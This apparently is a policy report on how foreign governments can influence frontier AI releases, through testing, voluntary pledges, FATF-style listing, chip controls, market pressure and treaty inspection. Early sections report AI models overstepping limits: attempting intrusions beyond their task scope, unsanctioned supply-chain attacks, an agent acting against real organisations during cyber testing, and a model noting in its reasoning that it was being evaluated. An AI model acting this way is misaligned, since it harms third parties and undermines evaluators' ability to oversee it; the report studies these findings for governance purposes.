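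OpenAI and UK AISI also reported different findings about Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, which used a decoy target, Sol tried to break into systems outside its task in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 28 September UK AISI announced that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ enough that the results could both be right. UK AISI published its comparison 25 days after the launch, too late to affect the original decision.

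Foreign tests have a better-documented effect on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes they had made after working with the British and American institutes. OpenAI had received more than a dozen reports from UK AISI about weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some led to engineering fixes. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after testers found a general way round them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, however, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Companies' own work presumably explains much of that gap. The public evidence mostly supports the claim that such findings help companies repair models they already intend to release. The UK government's *AI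 Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* makes the broader claim that they help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

Such repairs are less effective for open-weight models, because users can undo them. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training might undo the protection.

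Testing can also cause harm abroad. UK AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. Developers now have good reason to ask how a foreign tester will contain their models, though some could use the incident as an excuse to refuse access.

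### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. No other summit text comes this close to a rule about release. But the signatories never agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, as Tech Monitor noted at the time.

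Under the commitments, companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". This gives B no particular standing, because it is not the home government of A's developer. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined, which is more promising for B. If A and B agreed on a threshold in a forum, A's developer would already have promised to take it into account.

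Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't have prompted them. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the Paris deadline. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, wrote that it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk. The Seoul commitments probably led to this written rule about releases, although Meta itself decides which models are high-risk.

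METR's list doesn't include IBM, Mistral, Samsung or Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu both publish open weights, so their frameworks would be among those that matter most to a government in B's position, but neither company had produced one. DeepSeek, another major Chinese publisher of open weights, never signed.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found across the twelve would have scored 52%. The scores measure only the written frameworks, and a company could act more carefully than its framework requires. But most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken the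 promise it made in Seoul.

Companies have also changed their policies since Seoul. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

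The companies have a serious argument that if a careful developer stops alone, it may hand the lead to a careless one. But the Seoul promise contains no exception for competition. If every company makes its restraint depend on its rivals, one that refuses to take part can weaken the promises of all the others. A forum could help by giving each company good evidence that the others are keeping their promises. Companies now mostly have to rely on one another's announcements.

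### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually get access to a model late and for only a short time. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Astra rarely misbehaved, but it often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

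Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company during development, could partly solve this problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

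An evaluator who is present for months could see early versions of a model, repeat a disputed test and notice when staff ignore a warning. But evaluators may hesitate to report bad news if the company chooses them, pays them and controls what they may publish. They would need to report directly to the people who decide on release, since warnings given only to the team building the model can easily be ignored. For a foreign government, confidentiality may be the main obstacle, because an embedded evaluator who confirmed B's finding might not be allowed to tell B.

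### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 and the OECD together drafted the questions that companies answer in their reports on the Hiroshima code of conduct, and tested them with 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The final version opened in February 2025. The questions cover how companies assess and manage risks, respond to incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes the answers.

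Reporting is supposed to influence releases indirectly. To write a report, someone inside the company has to find out what the company actually does before releasing a model, and may discover that the answer would embarrass it. Customers, investors and officials can then compare the company's published answers with its competitors'.

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed in advance to report on how they apply the G7 Hiroshima AI code (Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*). Seven were Japanese, which probably reflects Japan's sponsorship of the process. Meta and xAI weren't on the list. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CAIDP, an American policy group, still counted 25 reporting organisations in May 2026 (*Hiroshima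 AI Process*), so participation seems to have stalled after the first round. Some of these organisations were advisory firms and educational institutions rather than developers of frontier models, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

Readers also have to take the answers largely on trust. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that the OECD lists participants on its website but stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. The OECD encourages companies to update their reports once a year, but a leading developer may release several models in that time. The reports describe a company's general practices, so even a frank one may reveal little about a particular release.

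On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a streamlined second version, designed to attract more participants, particularly small and medium-sized businesses (OECD (2026)). This may well increase the number of reports, but it won't by itself bring in the missing frontier developers, whose releases worry other governments most.

### From Basel to national law

Voluntary rules have the most influence when national authorities turn them into law. The best-known example comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central bankers from the largest Western economies and Japan founded it in 1974, after a German bank failed and left foreign banks with losses. The Committee has no treaty, and its standards have no legal force until national authorities write them into law.

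Members of the Basel Committee agree on each banking standard by consensus. Each member then drafts a domestic version, consults banks, and adopts it as a law or regulation, which national supervisors enforce. The Committee keeps a public record of which standards each member has adopted, based on information from the members (Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025)). It also publishes reviews of whether each member's rules meet the agreed minimum.

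Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they need. Regulators found that some estimates were implausibly low. In 2017 the Committee agreed on an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the result of a standard formula. AI developers also assess the risks of their own models, so a forum could similarly require a common minimum test, whatever the results of a company's own evaluation.

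The 2017 package of reforms, the last part of Basel III, shows how long such a process can take. Members planned to apply it from 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. In 2024 about two-thirds of members expected to have all or most of it in place by the end of the year, and the rest by 2025 (riskcompliance.biz's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024)). By September 2025 the revised rules on credit and operational risk and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee (2025). In March 2026 about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms as a whole or were about to do so, and the others had only plans (MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026)).

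Most members wrote a non-binding text into law, but some took more than eight years to do so. RegAlert, a commercial service that tracks regulation, still lists the American version as a proposal. Britain postponed most of its version to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

Countries could adopt an AI standard faster if it required less, such as one agreed test before a developer publishes a model's weights. But it would still depend on national regulators with the power to enforce it, as would an AI version of the Financial Stability Board. If adoption took eight years, the models that prompted the standard would be obsolete by then.

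### Do voluntary measures bind only the willing?

Critics object that voluntary measures restrain the companies that need it least, because careless companies don't sign pledges. Some publishers of open-weight models have not issued safety frameworks, which supports this view. The testing record also supports it, since no public evidence shows that a foreign government's findings have stopped a release.

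However, a company's willingness to act can change. Some companies signed the Seoul commitments before they had a safety framework and then had to write one. A promise can also gain legal force later, as when California required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which many had already promised to do. Even without a new law, a company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deceiving its customers. Governments can use a promise in these ways only if it is definite, which is a good reason to press for precise promises.

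The most capable developers have also been among the more willing to take part in voluntary measures, so these measures may cover the first models that have a dangerous ability. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, tests of closed models give other governments a few months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Governments can use that time to fix security flaws in their own systems, whether or not the open-weight developer cooperates.

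This doesn't fully answer the critics, because voluntary arrangements work well when a company wants to release a model and make it safer, but poorly when the safest choice is to give up a release the company badly wants.

### B's approach to the developer

A's developer let B's institute test the model in April, so it is at least partly willing to cooperate. On 2 May, B should send the test records to both the developer's technical contacts and whoever will make the final decision. B could also propose that a tester acceptable to both sides repeat the test by mid-May. If the developer has an embedded evaluator, that evaluator could repeat the test on the developer's premises, so the model would not have to leave them.

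B could also suggest that, instead of cancelling the release, the developer offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights several months later, after B's water and electricity companies have repaired their software. The delay would still give those companies useful time for repairs even if, as the developer might reply, someone else will publish an equally capable model by then.

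If the developer signed the Seoul commitments, B can ask whether the finding crosses one of the developer's risk thresholds and, if so, how the developer will keep the risk below that threshold after the weights are public. Unless a second test shows that B was wrong, the developer can't rely on safeguards that a few days of retraining can remove. It would have to explain why the threshold doesn't apply, change its plans, or break its promise in full view of its customers. If its framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, B's question will at least make that clear.

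A Hiroshima report would help only if the developer had described its pre-release checks in enough detail for B to compare them with what happened in April. A Basel-style standard would come too late for this model, though the finding could be useful evidence for one. If the developer has signed nothing and published nothing about its safety practices, it can receive B's test records and still upload the weights on 1 June as planned.

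## Pressure through listing, market access and supply

A developer that turns down every request may still respond to economic pressure. Members of a forum can apply it by publishing a list of countries whose rules fall short of a standard, closing their markets to those countries' products, or withholding something those countries need. The government under pressure remains formally free to decide, though states disagree about when such pressure becomes unlawful coercion. Governments have used all three methods in other fields for decades, usually with more success against small economies than large ones.

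### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its work now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. It has no treaty. Ministers approve its mandate, the OECD houses its secretariat in Paris, and its roughly forty members decide by consensus. Its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

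The process starts with a mutual evaluation. Officials from other countries read the laws of the country under review, then spend about two weeks there questioning ministries, police and banks. They grade the laws against each Recommendation and the results under eleven headings, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. A country with poor grades normally gets at least a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on the "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains that a country on this list has committed to fixing its deficiencies by agreed deadlines.

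A country leaves the grey list after finishing its plan and passing an on-site inspection. Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco did so in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, while Vietnam received a warning about its slow progress. The black list, for the worst cases, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to check business with Myanmar more closely.

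Neither list directly binds banks. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* stresses that American banks' duties come from American law, and that grey-listing doesn't by itself require closer checks on every customer connected with the country. But an American bank that holds accounts through which foreign banks make dollar payments must consider how well each foreign bank's home country controls money laundering. The American bank risks a heavy fine if criminals use such an account, and may earn very little from it, so it can reasonably ask for more paperwork, raise its fees or close the account. FATF's members thus exert much of their pressure by publishing a judgement that private companies have their own reasons to act on.

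### What grey-listing achieves

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. They used machine learning to choose which other economic and political influences on investment to control for. Separate estimates put the fall at 3.0% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows such as bank loans.

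For a country with an economy of $100 billion, 7.6% of GDP would mean $7.6 billion less foreign capital. Listing may not cause all of that loss, because FATF doesn't pick countries at random, and investors may leave a badly run country for the same reasons that put it on the list. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina et al., 2017) found that FATF's blacklisting had no general effect on international bank flows. Listing probably does reduce foreign capital in many countries, but 7.6% is a poor guide to what any particular country will lose.

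In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse traced how long countries took to criminalize terrorist financing in the form that FATF requires. Countries on FATF's lists did so sooner than others, and the pressure was stronger on countries that depended more on international finance. In her account, banks abroad become wary of a listed country, and its own banks then lobby their government for the missing laws. Thailand, for example, moved to FATF's more serious list in February 2012, passed a law on terrorist financing a year later, and was delisted in June 2013.

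A government can pass a law much faster than it can train investigators to enforce it. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF president Giles Thomson as saying that assessors rated 84% of outcomes in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. Laws written to satisfy FATF can also serve other purposes. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law on the financing of weapons proliferation that gave its interior ministry wide powers over charities. Human rights groups condemned the law, and FATF still grey-listed Turkey the following year.

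FATF's critics also accuse it of demanding more from weak countries than from strong ones. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as customers and emailing more than 7,000 requests to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. In nearly half the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of international pressure, obeyed the identification rule more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries.

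In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for identifying the real owners of companies, but never grey-listed it. FATF's members can fairly reply that FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring 19 June 2026* (2026) included Monaco and the British Virgin Islands as well as Syria and Yemen, and that since 2024 they have focused on richer countries and given the poorest longer to improve. Even so, no US government has yet had reason to fear being listed.

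An AI forum could copy the evaluations and the list fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding organizations that would act on the list as banks do. A hospital that buys software from a listed country has no supervisor that would fine it for doing so, and may never hear about the list. The forum's members would first have to give their own companies a reason to care, for instance by requiring power and water companies to check how a model's home country regulates it. They would also need agreed standards, and the AI institutes are still discussing how to judge a dangerous test result.

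### Certifying a country's rules

The most developed proposal for using market access comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work roughly as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's regulation meets the standards. It certifies the country and leaves individual companies and projects to national regulators.
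3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members can also refuse to export specialised hardware and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. The organisation may require a country to adopt both bans before certifying it, so each new member adds to the pressure on those outside.

In its summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, starts from the concern that national rules will not be enough without international coordination. Certification has a political advantage because foreign inspectors don't need to enter private laboratories or see unreleased models. Each government keeps control of its own developers, and foreign inspectors check only whether it does so competently.

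The scheme has two drawbacks for B. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether engineers had used an uncertified country's model to design a car. And since the organisation certifies a country's system of regulation, a properly certified A could still let this release go ahead. A would have a regulator that had to consider B's finding, which is more than B has now, but B could not veto the release.

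This approach is partly modelled on aviation. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well governments supervise their airlines, and it publishes a warning when it finds a significant safety concern. Other governments, not ICAO, decide how to respond, and they can refuse to let a plane land. Under ICAO's founding treaty, countries must recognise each other's safety certificates only if the certificates meet the minimum international standards.

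In 2015, after an audit, ICAO warned that Thailand's regulator had not vetted the country's airlines properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States, which runs its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand that December. Thailand reorganised its regulator and examined its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The United States did not restore the higher rating until April 2025. It also downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't open new routes to the United States until 2023, by which time Mexico had changed its aviation law.

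This is about as close as international practice comes to using market access to change domestic regulation. It works because an airline has to fly its planes into the country that objects. The developer of a hosted model similarly needs customers, payments and often data centres abroad. But people can use downloaded weights without the developer having any of these in their country.

No group of states has adopted country certification for AI. The EU can restrict a dangerous model in its own market, but it assesses the model rather than the country. The closest equivalent to a country test was the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners, caps for many other countries, and a presumption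 of refusal for the most sensitive ones. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, though not open weights. Access therefore depended on a country's status, as Trager and colleagues had suggested, but the US government assigned that status, and no independent body audited any country's regulation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

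### Nuclear suppliers and the exception for India

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It has no charter and works by consensus. Its 48 participating governments agree on guidelines about what to sell and on what conditions, then apply them through their own export laws. Since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country unless it opens all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. (The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers are exempt.)

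India hadn't signed the treaty, so the guidelines didn't make its weapons programme unlawful, but they made nuclear power more expensive. India had to design most of its reactors itself, and by 2008 it was so short of uranium that they ran at around half capacity. It still kept its weapons, and tested more of them in 1998.

The United States then wanted a closer partnership with India and asked the other suppliers to make an exception for it. Any one of them could block the exception, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted. After heavy American lobbying and a renewed Indian promise not to test, the group approved the exception on 6 September 2008. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and kept the rest closed. It could then buy uranium and reactors from abroad without giving up its weapons or signing the treaty.

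Defenders of the exception say that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection and recognised India's record of not spreading its technology to others. Critics say that every other government learned from it that a country with a large enough market can hold out until the rules are relaxed. The critics' point seems to me more relevant to AI, because states with leading developers also tend to be ones that others want as partners. The need for consensus has since worked against India too, as China has blocked the full membership that India has sought since 2016.

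### US controls on AI chips

The most advanced AI chips also come from very few suppliers. American companies design most of them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies found a way round the restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

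A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a US licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals the output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers years after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

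Exporters now also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final customer is an American-owned company and the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. The licensing rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

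These are national measures that no forum agreed to, even though they affect data centres on every continent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted under an American statute and described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The public could comment only after the rule took effect. Three days before it did, Singapore was still assessing the impact, Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

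The legal basis for restricting remote access is open to question even within the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice.

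By acting alone, the United States avoided the kind of veto that has paralysed the Wassenaar Arrangement. This also made the policy less stable, since one administration wrote the Diffusion Rule and the next dropped it within four months. Suppliers in other countries can also weaken a national control, though the United States claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

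The controls have a more basic flaw as a way to influence deployment decisions. Licensing depends on where the customer's parent company is, so a Chinese developer that tests its models carefully faces the same restriction as one that doesn't. Pressure can change a decision only if a different decision would end the pressure. The United States could offer chips in return for a second test before publication, for example, but its current rule contains no such offer.

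### Retaliation and legitimacy

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in Global Times, a state newspaper. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China has effective ones. In December 2024 it responded to an earlier round of chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, and that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

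China suspended the ban that November as part of a truce. On 24 November 2026, days after the new chip rule took effect, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America that exporters still need licences and cannot supply the US military (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient but had "many options" (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*).

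The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

Countries outside the dispute have fewer ways to retaliate. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) of data centre-related investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The day after the announcement, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell by nearly 20%. The Commerce Department has also said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or add names to its list of restricted foreign entities. This pressure on Malaysia does not seem to be a response to its own AI policy.

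The strongest defence of economic pressure is that nobody owes a foreign developer a market or a supply of chips. If a release endangers other countries, they may reasonably decline to do business as usual with those responsible. But a country's ability to apply this pressure depends on its power, which has little to do with whose models are dangerous. A forum can reduce this problem by publishing its standard in advance, evaluating its own members against it, hearing the accused country and stating what would end the pressure. FATF formally does all of these, yet people still complain about its treatment of the United States. A government acting alone has to adopt these safeguards itself, and usually has less reason to.

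### What the release is worth

Whether pressure would change the decision in the test case depends largely on how much money is involved. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer's existing products bring in $10 billion a year in sales, with a profit of 25 cents on each dollar. Of those sales, $6 billion come from its home market in A, $0.5 billion from B, $1 billion each from C and D, and $1.5 billion from E. The developer expects to gain $600 million by publishing the weights, mostly from customers who try the free model and then pay for other services. The other states threaten to close their markets to its products for a year if it goes ahead.

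| States that close their markets | Sales lost | Profit lost | More than the $600 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $0.5 billion | $125 million | No |
| B and E | $2 billion | $500 million | No |
| B, D and E | $3 billion | $750 million | Yes |
| B, C, D and E | $4 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

The developer will also consider the probability *p* that the states carry out the threat. The threat deters the developer when *p* times the lost profit exceeds the gain. This requires *p* to be above 80% with B, D and E, and above 60% with all four. Those probabilities are hard to reach because closing a market also hurts local businesses that use the products, and those businesses will complain to their ministers.

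A large home market weakens the threat further, because the $6 billion of sales in A are never at risk. If the developer sold $9.5 billion at home and $0.5 billion abroad, all four states together could cost it no more than $125 million. A developer that gives its models away and has no sales in B, C, D or E would lose nothing.

Open weights make this pressure less useful after launch. If the model were a hosted service, the four states could keep their markets closed until the developer repaired or withdrew it. Once the weights are public, keeping the markets closed would serve only as a warning for next time, while continuing to hurt the states' own companies. The developer can foresee that the states will be tempted to reopen them early, which lowers *p*. An import ban wouldn't keep the files out of B, and cutting off chips in May wouldn't help because the model is already trained and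 uploading it takes very little computing power.

Pressure on A's whole economy would be harder to ignore. Suppose A exports $40 billion a year of goods containing its AI to the other four states, at a 10% profit. If they refused those goods under a certification scheme, A's companies would lose $4 billion a year in profit, nearly seven times what the developer gains. Carmakers with no stake in the release would lobby A's government to regulate it, much as banks do in grey-listed countries. But the four states would have to do without the goods, and A could retaliate by cutting off the hosted models their companies rely on. They would also need to have built the scheme years before May.

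B has the best chance of success if it asks the developer to delay the release instead of giving it up. Giving up the release would cost the developer $600 million, but waiting two months for a second test might cost only $50 million. B could announce that its public bodies and utilities will stop buying from the developer for a year if it publishes before the test is complete. If those buyers account for $300 million of the developer's sales in B, the developer could lose $75 million in profit, so it should wait if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to act. B can do this without any other state's consent and can end the pressure on the day the test is finished.

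## Treaties that give an international body a say over deployment

B would not need to use its purchases for leverage if A had agreed by treaty to let an outside body examine releases like this one. EU members have done something close to this by letting the European Commission restrict a model in their market. No worldwide treaty does the same, and WAICO's known functions don't include reviewing releases. But governments have accepted outside inspectors for nuclear material and chemicals, and several proposals would extend such inspections to AI.

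### Consent and the *Wimbledon*

In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, reached the Kiel Canal with munitions for Poland. Germany refused to let the ship through, arguing that it had to stay neutral between Poland and Soviet Russia. Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open to ships of every country at peace with it, but it argued that no treaty could have taken away a right as basic as neutrality.

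The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923 and awarded France compensation. The judges accepted that a treaty limits what a state may do, but they refused to call this a loss of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". If a state had ratified a treaty that let an international body postpone AI releases, a postponement would carry out the state's own earlier decision, and its minister could no longer call the release a purely domestic matter.

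The judges also accepted that courts should read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is in doubt. An AI treaty that promised only "appropriate international oversight" would therefore give an international body very little to rely on. Germany had signed at Versailles under threat of renewed war, so the case is a poor example of free consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that a state obtains by threatening force is now void, but the convention has no equivalent rule for economic pressure.

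Consent only partly answers the objection. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and members can usually leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A government ratifying an AI treaty in 2027 also can't know what thresholds the body will set in 2030, and the more freedom the body has to change its rules, the less that government's original consent covers.

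### Inspectors for nuclear material and chemicals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept these checks, called safeguards, on all its nuclear material. Each government declares what it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with the material and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

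Iraq accepted safeguards and still ran a secret weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a country gives more information and lets inspectors visit more sites, usually with 24 hours' notice. Countries choose whether to sign one, and more than 140 have brought one into force.

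A host government can't veto an inspection, but it can refuse to let the inspectors in. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and the next month announced for the first time that it would leave the treaty. The response to a refusal depends on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which can decide by vote, and then on the Security Council. In September 2005 the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after an Iranian opposition group had revealed a secret enrichment plant.

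The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much faster procedure. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Inspectors must get inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of reaching the country.

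| | IAEA safeguards | Additional Protocol | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | IAEA staff, or the Director General for a special inspection | IAEA staff | Any member state |
| Who can block it | Nobody lawfully, though the host can refuse entry | Nobody lawfully, though the host can refuse entry | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours |
| What follows a breach | The Board reports the state to the Security Council | The Board reports the state to the Security Council | Members can suspend the state's rights, recommend sanctions or refer the case to the UN |

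No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that did so might have to reveal intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a request for an inspection in return. The procedure may deter cheating just by existing, but there is no good way to tell. Governments dealt with Syria's chemical weapons through special investigations instead, and in April 2021 the treaty's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

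Neither the IAEA nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons weighs the benefits of a lawful civilian product against its dangers and then decides whether to allow it. This is another important difference between the precedents and what B proposes. The IAEA doesn't license reactors, so each government decides for itself whether to operate one, even if its neighbours are worried. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have banned a class of weapons outright, and inspectors check that no member has any.

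### The leaders' statement of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short statement on the most capable models. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
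2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

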